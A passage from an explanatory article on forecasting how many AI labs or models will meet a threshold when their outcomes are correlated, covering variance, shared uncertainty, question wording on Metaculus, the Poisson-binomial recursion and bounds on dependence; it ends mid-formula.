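# Forecasting how many AI labs or models will meet a threshold when their outcomes are correlated

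## Why individual probabilities do not settle the count

A count forecast is a forecast of how many members of a group will do something by a given date. Examples include how many of the leading AI labs (the companies that build the largest models) will fail a safety evaluation next year, how many will sign a code of practice, and how many models will exceed a limit on training compute (the amount of calculation used to build them). A useful forecast gives a probability to each possible count. Most forecasters begin by estimating a probability for each lab separately, since most of the evidence concerns particular labs. They then have to turn these probabilities into a distribution for the total, but the separate probabilities do not contain enough information to do that.

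Other fields ran into this problem long ago. *Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures*, by Hisakado, Kitsukawa and Mori, mentions two examples. Toxicologists who counted the affected foetuses in a litter found that the standard formula fitted their data poorly, and credit analysts must price the risk that many borrowers default together. Outcomes are correlated in these cases because foetuses in a litter share a mother and borrowers share an economy. Outcomes for AI labs can be correlated too, because the labs share tests, laws, suppliers and published research.

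### The terms and the example

A *unit* is one lab, model or system that could meet the threshold in the question. The *count*, S, is the number of units that meet it by the resolution date. The *individual probability*, or marginal probability, is the chance that a given unit meets the threshold, without assuming anything about the other units' outcomes.

The running example is a group of ten labs that each face an evaluation, a test of the lab's model against a stated standard. Each lab has a 20% chance of failing. Failing counts as meeting the threshold here, so S is the number of labs that fail.

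For ten labs, the *joint distribution* gives the probability of each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of passes and failures, such as lab A failing while the other nine pass. These probabilities must add up to one, and the ten labs' individual probabilities impose ten more conditions, which leaves 1,013 free parameters.

The usual way to fill the gap is to assume independence. Two outcomes are independent if learning one would not change the probability of the other. If two labs each have a 20% chance of failing and their outcomes are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. In the *independent case*, the results from any set of labs give no information about the rest.

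*Pairwise correlation*, written ρ, measures how far two labs depart from this. Score a failure as 1 and a pass as 0, and let p be the individual probability. For two labs with the same p, the definition that Hisakado and colleagues use comes down to

ρ = [P(both fail) − p²] / [p(1 − p)].

The correlation between two labs' outcomes is 0 when the outcomes are independent and 1 when the labs always pass or fail together. If each lab has a 20% chance of failing, a correlation of 0.3 more than doubles the chance that both fail, from 4% to 8.8%. A forecaster who learned that lab A had failed would then raise lab B's chance of failing from 20% to 44%, and one who learned that A had passed would lower it to 14%.

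Correlation can also be negative. Kadane (2014), in *Sums of Possibly Associated Bernoulli Variables*, gives the example of six seeds from one plant in one pot. Shared genes make the seedlings succeed or fail together, but they compete for light and nutrients, so one seedling's success reduces its neighbours' chances. One needs data to tell which effect is stronger. In the soybean data that Kadane analyses, the association was positive. Labs that use similar methods and compete for the same customers face similar opposing effects.

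The correlation between AI systems' outcomes can be very high. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports a test in which one copy of a language model started a task and handed it over to a second copy. Both copies failed on 90% of the missions where either failed, and the correlation between their outcomes was 0.916. Replacing the second copy with a different model weakened the dependence significantly, but choosing that model from another vendor made no further detectable difference. Two copies of a model are much more alike than two labs, so the result shows that near-total dependence does occur but does not provide an estimate for labs.

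### The expected count is always 2

The expected count is the average of S over all combinations, each weighted by its probability. For the ten labs it is 10 × 0.2 = 2, and dependence does not change it.

Correlation does not change the expected number of failures. Suppose two labs each have a 20% chance of failing. If they are independent, both fail with probability 0.04 and exactly one fails with probability 0.32, so the expected number of failures is 2 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.32 = 0.4. If their correlation is ρ = 0.3, both fail with probability 0.088 and exactly one fails with probability 0.224, so the expected number is still 0.4. The correlation moves some probability from "one fails" to "both fail" and an equal amount to "neither fails", which keeps each lab's probability of failing at 20%. In general, the expected number of failures is the sum of the labs' individual probabilities, whether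 or not the labs are correlated or have equal probabilities.

A forecaster who needs only the expected number can make ten careful individual forecasts and add up the probabilities, without judging how the outcomes depend on one another.

### The spread is not

The variance of the count, the average squared distance from its mean, does depend on how the labs move together. The variance of a sum equals the sum of the separate variances plus a covariance for every ordered pair. One lab's yes/no outcome has variance p(1 − p), and by the definition of correlation each pair of labs has covariance ρp(1 − p). There are n labs and n(n − 1) ordered pairs, so

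Var(S) = np(1 − p) + n(n − 1)ρp(1 − p) = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

For ten independent labs, the variance is 10 × 0.16 = 1.6. At ρ = 0.3, the 90 ordered pairs add 90 × 0.3 × 0.16 = 4.32, bringing it to 5.92. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, rises from about 1.3 labs to about 2.4. Statisticians call the excess variance over the independent case *overdispersion*.

Correlation has a larger effect on the spread of the count as the group grows, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of labs. With a hundred labs at 20% each, the expected count is 20, and the standard deviation is 4 if the outcomes are independent but about 22 if every pair has a correlation of ρ = 0.3. Adding labs averages out the luck specific to each one, but not the factors they share.

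At the other end, Kadane proves that a correlation common to all pairs of n labs can be no lower than −1/(n − 1), because a variance cannot be negative. For ten labs the minimum is about −0.11, which corresponds to exactly two labs failing every time. The correlation can go much further above zero than below it.

Two extreme cases show how much correlation matters. If the ten labs are independent, the chance that none fails is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, and the binomial formula (the standard formula for a count of independent events with equal probabilities) gives a 3% chance that five or more fail. If the labs instead all pass or all fail together, perhaps because they license the same underlying model, S is either 0 or 10. The chance that none fails is then 80%, and the chance that five or more fail is 20%. Each lab still has a 20% chance of failing and the expected count is still 2, although a count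 of exactly 2 is now impossible.

According to *Exchangeable Bernoulli distributions* (2021), if n units each have the same probability p, their count can follow any distribution from 0 to n whose mean is np. For the ten labs, the individual probabilities therefore fix the mean at 2 but not the shape of the distribution. Setting ρ = 0.3 also fixes the variance, but the distribution could still have quite different shapes.

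### Correlation that comes from shared ignorance

Forecasters should not assume that labs' outcomes are independent just because the labs train different models separately, do not coordinate, and do not cause one another's failures. In a forecast, ρ describes what the forecaster could learn about one lab's outcome from another's, which does not require a causal link between the labs.

Tosses of a coin with unknown bias can be correlated even though they don't influence each other. Suppose a bag holds three coins that land heads 10% of the time and one fair coin, and someone draws a coin at random and tosses it twice without knowing which kind it is. The chance of heads on the first toss is 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 20%. If the first toss lands heads, the probability that the coin is fair rises from 25% to 62.5%, and the chance of heads on the second toss rises from 20% to 35%. If the first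 toss lands tails, the chance of heads on the second falls to about 16%. The correlation between the two tosses is 0.19 for someone who doesn't know which coin was drawn and zero for someone who does.

In a forecast about labs, the evaluation corresponds to the coin and the labs to the tosses. Suppose the forecaster gives a 25% chance that the test will be hard, in which case each lab fails with probability 50%, and a 75% chance that it will be easy, in which case each fails with probability 10%. Each lab's probability of failing is still 20%. The labs' outcomes would be independent if the difficulty were known, but the forecaster doesn't know it, so the variance of the count is 4.3, compared with 1.6 in the independent case.

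The 20% already allows for the difficulty of the test, and it is the correct figure for any single lab. But multiplying ten such figures together is a mistake, because it treats each lab as if it took a separately drawn test. All ten labs take the same test, so if it is hard for one, it is hard for all of them.

If all units share one unknown chance of meeting the threshold, ρ equals the variance of that chance divided by p(1 − p), which is 0.03/0.16 in the example. A variance is never negative, so uncertainty about the shared chance can only raise the correlation. Hisakado and colleagues make the same observation about all models of this type. They also cite a converse theorem by Bruno de Finetti, which shows that in an unlimited series of yes/no outcomes whose order carries no information, the joint distribution is always that of a coin of unknown bias, for some spread of possible biases.

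Engineers who estimate the safety of structures call uncertainty *aleatory* when it lies in the world, like the gusts of wind on a building, and *epistemic* when it belongs to the observer, as Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) put it in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*. One of their recommended methods separates the two into an outer layer for unknown parameters and an inner layer for chance events, as in the coin example. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) warn in *Aleatory or epistemic?* that epistemic uncertainty may create dependence among random events, and that an analyst who has misjudged the character of the uncertainty may overlook this dependence.

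There is some direct evidence of shared difficulty in AI systems. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, studied a two-stage system in which language models first classify network traffic and then identify the type of attack. Across six models and two datasets, the average correlation between errors at the two stages was 0.30, with values near zero on some tasks and well above the average on others. Li paired stages from the same model, from different models and at random, and traced the correlation to the difficulty of the particular sample, which could cause both stages to fail even when they used different models.

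Even when a forecaster knows exactly how hard the test will be, doubt about their own judgement remains a source of correlation. *Independence and Calibration in Decision Analysis* argues that people who are unsure whether their probabilities will match observed frequencies will never regard any two events as independent. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten labs a 20% chance of failing, but thinks that events they call 20% likely may really happen 10% or 30% of the time, with even odds. If lab A fails, that suggests their forecasts run low, so they should raise lab B's chance of failing. The resulting correlation is only about 0.06, but it raises the variance of the number of labs that fail from 1.6 to 2.5. Few forecasters can therefore justify assuming strict independence.

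### At least one, at least half, all

How much correlation matters depends on the decision. A regulator that must open an investigation as soon as any lab fails needs the probability that at least one does. An agency that can handle four investigations at a time, and would need emergency funds for a fifth, needs the probability that at least half of the ten labs fail. A ministry that will buy from any lab that has passed needs the probability that all ten fail, since only then would it have no lab to buy from. These probabilities differ greatly across the three cases of the ten-lab example.

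| | Independent labs | Test of unknown difficulty | One shared fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected count | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Variance | 1.6 | 4.3 | 16 |
| At least one fails | 89% | 74% | 20% |
| Five or more fail | 3% | 16% | 20% |
| All ten fail | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 4,100 | 20% |

Positive correlation typically lowers the chance of at least one failure and raises the chance that all fail, because the same expected number of failures is concentrated in fewer occasions, with more failures on each. Assuming independence therefore overstates the chance that the regulator will have to act. It also understates the danger for the ministry, here by a factor of more than two thousand even in the middle column. Li proves more generally that positive association makes a system more reliable if it breaks when any part breaks, and less reliable if it breaks only when every part does.

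Correlation can raise or lower the chance that at least half the labs fail. In the table it raises that chance because five failures is well above the expected count of 2. If each lab had an 80% chance of failing, the expected count would be 8, and the chance of five or more failures would fall from over 99% if the labs were independent to 80% if they always failed or succeeded together.

The word "typically" is necessary because positive correlation between pairs is a weaker condition than positive association, which constrains the whole joint distribution. Suppose an evaluator always fails whichever of the ten labs comes last, and the test has a one-in-nine chance of a fault that fails every lab. If each lab is equally likely to come last, each still has a 20% chance of failing and the pairwise correlation is 0.44, but at least one failure is certain. Zero correlation between every pair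 does not determine the chance of at least one failure either, which is why *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (2020) can give only an upper bound on the chance of at least one event when the events are pairwise independent. For example, suppose exactly one lab fails with probability 60%, three with probability 20% and four with probability 20%, and every lab is equally likely to be among them. The mean is 2, the variance is 1.6 and ρ is zero, as in the independent case, but the chance that no lab fails is zero instead of 11%.

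## Wording a count question so that it can be resolved

The ten-lab example assumed that everyone agrees which labs are in the group and which of them failed. Real questions often leave room for doubt about both. Metaculus, a website that publishes a combined forecast from volunteers' submissions, *resolves* a question by settling its answer under written criteria. For a count question, the criteria must specify which labs can add to the count, what each must do, by what date and on whose evidence. The form of the answer also determines how much a forecast reveals about dependence between outcomes.

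### Who is on the roster

The *roster* is the list of units that the count covers. A fixed roster names its members or points to a list that can no longer change. For example, Metaculus (2024) named three labs in *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all...* and asked whether any of them would announce before 2026 that it was pausing large training runs for safety reasons. RyanBeck (2023) used an existing list in *How many of the AI developers who published safety policies in advance...*. It consisted of the companies in the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, published shortly before the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023. RyanBeck asked how many of them would express before 2025 an intent to abide by the G7 Code of Conduct, a voluntary code for AI developers.

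Unless the resolution criteria list the labs, people may disagree about which ones count, even if the title gives a year. For example, in June 2026 Metaculus had a question on how many of "the top 2026 AI labs" would mention animal welfare in their models' guidelines at the end of 2034. The year rules out a lab founded in 2030, but it doesn't settle which labs were at the top in 2026.

An open roster admits any lab or model that meets a definition at the relevant time. dschwarz, PeterWildeford and will_aldred (2023) asked for the size of such a roster in *How many Frontier AI labs will there be on Dec 31, 2025?* Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023) concerned a statement, before 2026, committing the labs to constrain their AI's capabilities. A copy of that question on Manifold, another forecasting site, lists the four labs that qualified in April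 2023: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind. Others, such as Meta and Amazon, would qualify if they increased their training compute roughly tenfold.

New entrants soon arrived. PeterWildeford's *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in a non-Democracy before 2026?* (2023) resolved Yes in September 2023, four months after it opened, and dschwarz and will_aldred's *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* (2023) resolved Yes in May 2024.

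Adding labs to the roster changes the odds even if no lab changes its behaviour. Suppose each lab has a 50% chance of taking some step, independently of the others. With four labs, the chance that at least three take it is 31%, and the chance that all of them do is 6%. With six labs, those chances are 66% and under 2%.

Mergers cause the opposite problem. Manifold's *Will xAI AI be a Major AI Lab by 2025?* would resolve No if an existing top lab absorbed xAI, but a purchase by a company outside the top tier, such as Apple, would not rule out a Yes. A count question needs a similar rule for every unit. If lab A buys lab B and A's result stands for both, one passing result adds two to the count. If B is dropped from the roster instead, a ten-lab count can no longer exceed nine.

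The worst definitions depend on the outcome being forecast. Suppose a question calls a lab "frontier" if its largest recent training run is within a factor of 100 of the largest anywhere, and asks how many frontier labs will be keeping to a cap on training compute in 2030. A lab that keeps to the cap while a rival does not will fall behind and eventually leave the roster, so the count can fall because labs complied. One very large training run could also push several labs off the roster together, which makes their outcomes correlated. Fixing the roster on the date the question opens avoids both effects. The joint-statement question partly avoids them, because a signatory only has to be a frontier lab at the time of the statement.

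### What counts as meeting the threshold

Companies often do part of what a question describes. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation non-profit METR, reports that sixteen companies agreed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish safety policies, and that four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one. If a question from early 2024 had asked how many companies would "adopt" a safety policy by the end of 2025, someone could have defended 12, 16 or 20 as the answer.

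Published policies also differ in substance. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge scored the policies that companies published before the UK summit against the government's list of good practices. It gave Anthropic 82% and Amazon 58%. Amazon's policy lost points partly because it did not commit to third-party auditing. Both companies count if the threshold is publishing a policy, but only Anthropic counts if the threshold is a score of 70%.

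Metaculus's checklist for reviewing questions includes checking whether the headline makes a stronger or weaker claim than the resolution criteria. The G7 question does well on this point because its title uses the phrase "express an intent to abide". A shorter title about companies "following" the code would have led readers to expect evidence of conduct, even though a sentence in a press release might have been enough.

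### By when, and on whose evidence

"On 31 December 2025" refers to the situation on that day, whereas "before 2026" covers anything that happens up to then. A lab that signs a code and withdraws before that day counts only under the second wording. A Metaculus question with the short title "Leading Lab No Safety" shows the difference. It appears beside Metaculus' *3 AI labs constrain capabilities before 2026?* in a copy from June 2026. The "Leading Lab No Safety" question had resolved Yes for 2026, but forecasters gave 28% for 2030 and 20% for 2036. Those figures make sense only if each one is about that year alone, because otherwise the Yes for 2026 would also have settled 2030 and 2036.

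The evidence may arrive long after the event. A lab can finish training a model in May and reveal its size in September, or never. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* covers whether anyone will train a model with at least 10²⁷ operations before June 2027. It relies on developers' own statements and on estimates from the research group Epoch AI, so it can resolve even if the developer stays silent. Metaculus' *Will all frontier labs dedicate at least 10% of compute to alignment/safety* has no readily available outside estimate, and its answer depends on internal budgets that labs may not publish.

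Question writers can allow for late disclosure by setting one deadline for the lab to act and another, some months later, for evidence to emerge. The count will still include only cases that become public, so forecasters have to predict disclosure as well as conduct. A new reporting law could reveal several cases at once.

### What each form of answer reveals

The table gives the combined forecasts that Metaculus showed for five questions at different dates, with intervals in brackets where the site gave them.

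| Question | June 2025 | Sept 2025 | Nov 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of frontier labs at the end of 2025 | 5.28 | 5.56 (4.2–7.7) | 6 (4.64–8.06) | |
| Three or more labs issue a joint statement before 2026 | 10% (5%–17.2%) | 4% | 0.5% | Resolved No |
| Any of three named labs announces a pause before 2026 | 2.5% (1%–5%) | | 0.1% | |
| Every frontier lab collaborates on safety on 1 January 2030 | 16% | | 7% | 11% |
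| No more than one new leading lab before 2030 | | | 40.8% | 49.8% |

A single number with an interval gives the centre and width of the distribution, but a forecaster should be careful when comparing it with a sum of individual probabilities, because the sum is a mean and the centre of a forecast is usually a median. In the ten-lab example, the mean is 2 whether the labs are independent or face a test of unknown difficulty, but the median is 2 in the first case and 1 in the second. The middle half of the distribution hardly changes, from 1 to 3 in the first case to 0 to 3 in the second. Most of the difference is in the upper tail, which a narrow interval leaves out.

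A single "at least k" probability is even less informative. The chance that three or more of the ten labs fail is 32% if they are independent and 29% if the test's difficulty is unknown. It would also be 29% if the labs were independent and each had a 19% chance of failing, so the drop from 32% could come from a small change in the individual probabilities or a large change in dependence. Another problem with the joint-statement question is that the labs must all sign the same document, so the forecast is mostly about whether anyone will produce one they are willing to sign.

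"Any" and "all" are the extreme cases of "at least k". The 2.5% chance that any of the three named labs pauses is consistent with a 0.8% chance for each lab if they decide independently, or 2.5% for each if they would only pause together.

The range is much wider for Metaculus' *Will every frontier AI lab collaborate with at least one other frontier...*, which stood at 11% in June 2026. If there were six equally likely labs, that 11% would imply that each lab's chance of collaborating was 69% if they were independent and 11% if all six always moved together. It could be as high as 85% if no more than one lab ever held out. The wording also makes the labs' outcomes partly dependent, because a lab cannot collaborate with itself, so a count of exactly one is impossible, and one industry-wide project could bring in every lab.

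Sub-questions at several cut-offs are more informative, provided that forecasters know what the cut-offs mean. RyanBeck's G7 question has three, labelled 1, 4 and 5. The first resolved Yes and the other two No. If the labels mean "at least", then one, two or three developers endorsed the code. If they mean "exactly", only one did. The two readings also constrain forecasts differently. "At least" probabilities cannot rise as the cut-off rises, while "exactly" probabilities can rise or fall but cannot total more than 100%. Adding "or more" to each label would remove the ambiguity.

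For "at least" questions, two cut-offs work well, one below the expected count and one above it, such as one and five for the ten labs. This is because positive correlation typically lowers the probability of reaching the lower cut-off and raises that of reaching the higher one.

A full set of bins gives the distribution itself, up to the width of the bins. Metaculus' *Before 2030, how many new AI labs will be leading labs* (2024) counts labs that reach the leading group within two years of their founding. At some point before November 2025, when 24 people had submitted forecasts, the probabilities were:

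| New leading labs | 0 or 1 | 2 or 3 | 4 or 5 | 6 or 7 | 8 or 9 | 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 48.9% | 36.4% | 10.5% | 3.1% | 0.9% | 0.1% |

These bins allow a rough test for dependence. Since p(1 − p) is never more than p, the variance of an independent count can never exceed its mean. Splitting each bin evenly between its two numbers gives a mean of about 1.9 and a variance of about 3.2, which suggests positive correlation. That would be reasonable, as cheap chips or plentiful investment would help many new labs at once. (Disagreement among the forecasters can also widen a combined distribution.)

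Wide bins weaken this test. If all the probability in the first bin is assigned to 1, and all the probability in each other bin to its lower number, the mean is still 1.9 but the variance falls to 1.8, and the evidence of correlation disappears. Merging 0 and 1 also hides the probability that no new lab succeeds, which is one of the figures most sensitive to dependence. For a small roster, using a separate bin for each count adds little work and avoids both problems.

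Separate questions for each lab, like those in Metaculus's 17-lab group on evaluations for dangerous behaviour, give each lab's probability but not the correlations between outcomes.

### One ruling can move every lab

Unclear wording in a count question creates correlation between outcomes, because whoever resolves the question will normally apply the same reading to every lab or model. It is also unfair to forecasters, which is the problem usually discussed. *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* describes a market on Kalshi, an exchange for bets on future events, where many traders lost money because the detailed criteria did not match the headline question.

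Suppose ten labs act independently, and each has a 10% chance of plainly meeting the threshold and a 50% chance of doing something borderline. The resolver has a 20% chance of accepting borderline cases and will treat all ten labs alike. Each lab then has a 10% + 20% × 50% = 20% chance of counting, as in the running example. That chance is 10% if the resolver rejects borderline cases and 60% if the resolver accepts them, so the ambiguous wording alone creates a correlation of ρ = 0.04/0.16 = 0.25 between the labs' outcomes. Compared with independent outcomes, this raises the variance of the count from 1.6 to 5.2 and the chance that five or more labs count from 3% to 17%.

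The expected count of 2 is a weighted average across two different questions, one with an expected count of 1 and the other with 6. If the question writer defines the borderline cases in advance, the forecaster knows which question to answer.

A real borderline case arose in July 2026, when employees of the leading labs, including senior executives, signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The statement does not call for a stop or a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). The joint-statement question had closed seven months earlier. If it had still been open, a strict resolver would have counted no labs, because the signers were employees rather than the labs themselves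 and a request for tools is not a commitment. A very lenient resolver might have counted three or four labs at once.

*Systematizing Epistemics* contrasts two ways to deal with such cases: writing out the details in advance, or stating general principles and a procedure for applying them later. The second may be unavoidable for events that nobody foresaw. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* recounts a 2016 bet about restaurants selling cultured meat. By late 2021 it was unclear what "regularly sell" and even "restaurant" meant, and the two sides needed an arbiter. In a count, a late ruling can change ten answers instead of the one at stake in a single-event bet, so there is a stronger case for settling the likely borderline cases before forecasting starts and leaving only the rest to an arbiter.

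### A question rewritten

Metaculus' *Will top institutions participating in the UK's global AI Safety Summit make...* asked about "concrete and meaningful commitments" to advance AI safety, and resolved No. The title does not specify which institutions are "top", how many must act, or how much a commitment must contain to be meaningful. Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing* lists ambiguous terms as a common failure, and this title has at least three. The No could mean that nobody made a commitment, that too few did, or that the commitments were too vague.

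A count version, written for the opening of the summit, could read:

> On 31 December 2024, how many of the companies that published a safety policy for the UK summit will have a public policy naming a capability or test result at which they will stop training or withhold a model?

The fine print would then say:

- The roster is the UK Government's list of companies as it stood on 1 November 2023. Nobody joins later. A company that closes or merges into another listed company stays on the roster and counts as not meeting the threshold.
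- The policy must say what the company "will" do. "May" or "will consider" is not enough. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, already public when the question opens, counts if it is still in force at the end of 2024.
- The evidence is the company's own website or an archived copy of it. The text must have been public by 31 December 2024, but forecasters may submit copies until 31 March 2025. A named arbiter decides any case that these rules do not cover.
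- Forecasters give a probability for each exact number, from zero up to the number of companies on the list.

The rewritten question is narrower than the original because it does not cover commitments on security, outside audits or sharing information with governments. Each of those would need its own question.

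## Computing the independent case and the limits on dependence

When a question has a separate answer for every possible count, the forecaster needs a probability for each count. If the labs' outcomes were independent, the forecaster could compute these from each lab's probability of meeting the threshold. The outcomes are rarely independent, but the calculation takes only a few minutes and gives a baseline to adjust for dependence. The individual probabilities also limit how large any such adjustment can be.

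### Adding one lab at a time

When the labs' probabilities differ, the independent count follows the *Poisson-binomial distribution* rather than the binomial. The direct way to find the probability that exactly k labs meet the threshold is to take every possible set of k labs, calculate the chance that those labs meet it and all the others do not, and add up the results. Tang and Tang (2019), in *The Poisson binomial distribution*, trace this formula back to Poisson. For 17 labs, computing the whole distribution this way would require 131,072 combinations.

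A recursion gives the same answer with much less work. Start with an empty roster, whose count is certain to be 0, and add one lab at a time. After adding a lab with probability p, the count can be j in two ways. Either it was already j and the new lab does not meet the threshold, or it was j − 1 and the new lab does. So

new P(j) = (1 − p) × old P(j) + p × old P(j − 1).

The first three labs in Metaculus' *Will leading AI labs have their models evaluated for dangerous behavior* (2024) illustrate the method. In a copy from November 2025, forecasters gave Google DeepMind a 50% chance, Microsoft 25% and Meta 14%.

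| Lab added | None | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind (50%) | 0.5 | 0.5 | | |
| Microsoft (25%) | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.125 | |
| Meta (14%) | 0.3225 | 0.4825 | 0.1775 | 0.0175 |

For example, the 0.4825 in the last row is 0.86 × 0.5 + 0.14 × 0.375. The first term is the probability that exactly one of the first two labs has its models evaluated and Meta does not, and the second is the probability that only Meta does. Two checks catch most mistakes. Each row must add up to 1, and the expected number of labs calculated from the last row must equal the sum of the individual probabilities, which is 0.89 here. The order of the labs does not affect the result.

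### All seventeen labs

The other fourteen labs in the group were xAI at 11%, Amazon at 10%, Apple at 7%, Mistral AI at 6%, Perplexity AI, Hugging Face and Cohere at 5% each, DeepSeek at 4.5%, Inflection, Alibaba, AI21 and C3.ai at 4% each, IBM at 3% and Baidu at 1%. The expected count is the sum of all seventeen probabilities, 1.625. If the labs are independent, the variance is 1.245 and the standard deviation is 1.12. The full recursion then gives a 15% chance that no lab has its models evaluated, 34% for exactly one lab, 30% for two and 20% for three or more.

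The seventeen labs do not include OpenAI or Anthropic, so these figures are not a forecast for leading labs in general. They also depend on whether the forecasters counted a lab's own tests or only an outsider's, which the title leaves unclear.

The inputs are also in doubt. In October 2025, a sidebar next to a different question (jleibowich and will_aldred, 2023) showed the same group with Google DeepMind at 20%, Microsoft at 4% and xAI at 3%. If the sidebar listed the labs from the highest probability down, none of the other fourteen was above 3%, and the expected count was at most 0.69. Under independence, the chance of no evaluations would then be at least 49% instead of 15%. One of the two copies may have been out of date. A forecaster should establish which probabilities are current before considering dependence.

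### When a Poisson approximation is good enough

The Poisson distribution is a standard approximation for counts of unlikely events. It assigns probability e^(−μ)μ^j/j! to a count of j, where μ is the expected count. The only input it needs is μ, which is the sum of the individual probabilities.

Lucien Le Cam showed in 1960 that, for independent units, the Poisson probability of any set of counts, such as "three or more", differs from the true probability by at most the sum of the squared individual probabilities. *Stein's Method for Multivariate Extremes* (2013) gives a short proof. It pairs each lab's yes/no outcome with a Poisson draw that has the same mean, arranged so that the two are equal as often as possible. If a lab meets the threshold with probability p, its pair differs with probability p(1 − e^(−p)), which is at most p². The two totals can differ only if at least one pair differs,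 and the probability of that is at most the sum of the probabilities for each pair.

For a hundred models with a 2% chance each, Le Cam's bound on the error is 100 × 0.02² = 4 percentage points, which is close enough for most forecasts. For the ten labs at 20%, it is 40 points, which is too large to show that the approximation is accurate. *Approximation and Convergence of Large Atomic Congestion Games* (2020) includes a sharper version that multiplies Le Cam's bound by (1 − e^(−μ))/μ, which lowers the ten-lab figure to 17 points. (Tang and Tang print a bound half this size, but that must be a slip, because for a single lab the error equals the sharper bound.) Having many units does not help if each one is likely to meet the threshold. With a hundred labs at 20%, the sharper bound is 20 points.

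For the seventeen labs, Le Cam's bound is 38 points and the sharper one is 19. The largest actual error is about 7 points.

| Labs evaluated | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, if independent | 15.1% | 34.4% | 30.3% | 14.6% | 4.5% | 1.1% |
| Poisson | 19.7% | 32.0% | 26.0% | 14.1% | 5.7% | 2.5% |

The Poisson distribution is too spread out because its variance equals its mean, whereas the variance of an independent count is lower than its mean. The error is small in percentage points, but the approximation more than doubles the estimated chance of five or more. A forecaster could mistake the extra spread for an allowance for dependence, but the approximation also assumes independence.

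Since a spreadsheet can run the recursion, the Poisson approximation is mainly useful when a roster includes many unlikely candidates and the forecaster can only roughly estimate their combined expected count. The forecaster can then use the recursion for the likely candidates and a Poisson distribution for the rest. Treating Google DeepMind and Microsoft exactly and the other fifteen labs as a Poisson count with mean 0.875 gives a probability of 0.5 × 0.75 × e^(−0.875) = 15.6% for no evaluations, close to the exact 15.1%.

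### Known differences between labs narrow the count

The seventeen probabilities run from 1% to 50%. It is tempting to think that such a mixed group must have a more uncertain count than a uniform one, but the opposite is true. Tang and Tang give the variance of an independent count as

Var(S) = n p̄(1 − p̄) − Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²,

where p̄ is the average probability. The first term is the variance if every lab had the average probability, and the second subtracts something for every lab that differs from it. Suppose that, of ten labs, two are certain to fail an evaluation and eight are certain to pass. The average is still 20%, but the count is always 2. A lab at 0% or 100% adds no uncertainty, and one at 1% adds very little.

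If each of the seventeen labs had the average probability of 9.6%, the variance would be 1.47 instead of 1.245. The chance of no evaluations would be 18% instead of 15%, and the chance of five or more would be 1.9% instead of 1.1%. Wassily Hoeffding proved that, among counts of independent outcomes with a given mean and number of units, the one with equal probabilities is the most spread out.

Uncertainty about which kind of lab one is dealing with has a different effect. Suppose a lab with weak safeguards has a 40% chance of failing and a lab with strong ones cannot fail. The expected count for ten labs is 2 in each of these cases:

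- The forecaster knows that five particular labs are weak and five are strong. The variance is 5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 1.2.
- Each lab is weak or strong with even odds, independently of the others. Each then has a plain 20% chance, and the variance is 1.6, as in the running example.
- All ten are weak or all ten are strong, with even odds. The variance is 5.2.

Only the last case has overdispersion, because it is the only one in which one lab's failure makes the others more likely to fail. A forecaster who wants a wider distribution should therefore look for something uncertain that the labs share. Large differences between companies, such as those between Google DeepMind and Baidu, don't justify widening it.

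The shape of a forecast can also reveal dependence. If the outcomes are independent, the distribution of the count has a single peak, or two equal ones at adjacent values, and Tang and Tang cite a proof that the peak is never more than one away from the mean. If a forecaster thinks that either almost no labs or almost all of them will sign a code, the distribution has two separate peaks, which no set of individual probabilities can produce without dependence.

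### Between 50% and 100% for at least one

Without the assumption of independence, the individual probabilities give only a range for the chance of at least one evaluation. For the seventeen labs, that chance is at least 50%, because Google DeepMind alone has a 50% chance. It is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, because the sum counts overlaps more than once. These limits go back to George Boole and Maurice Fréchet. The sum is also the expected count, and it narrows the range only when it is below 1. Here it is more than 1, so the upper limit is 100%. With the lower figures from the sidebar, the limits would be 20% and 69%.

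Both ends of the range are possible. For the upper end, suppose each lab's probability is the length of an arc, and the arcs are laid end to end around a circle of circumference 1. Google DeepMind's arc covers half the circle, Microsoft's covers the next quarter, and all the arcs together go around 1.625 times. A lab is evaluated if its arc covers a point chosen at random on the circle. Each lab keeps its own probability, but every point lies under one or two arcs, so the count is always 1 or 2, with a standard deviation of only 0.48.

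The lower end comes from the strongest possible positive dependence, where a single random number between 0 and 1 determines every outcome and each lab whose probability exceeds it is evaluated. This would happen if the labs stood in a fixed order of readiness and one uncertain event, such as a new law, decided how far down the order evaluations would reach. Microsoft would never be evaluated without Google DeepMind, and Baidu would be evaluated only if every other lab was. The chance of no evaluations is 50%, compared with 15% in the independent case, and the chance of five or more is 10% instead of 1.1%. The standard deviation rises to 3.4.

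Even then, the labs are not perfectly correlated. For two labs with different probabilities, the correlation is

ρ = [P(both) − p₁p₂] / √[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)],

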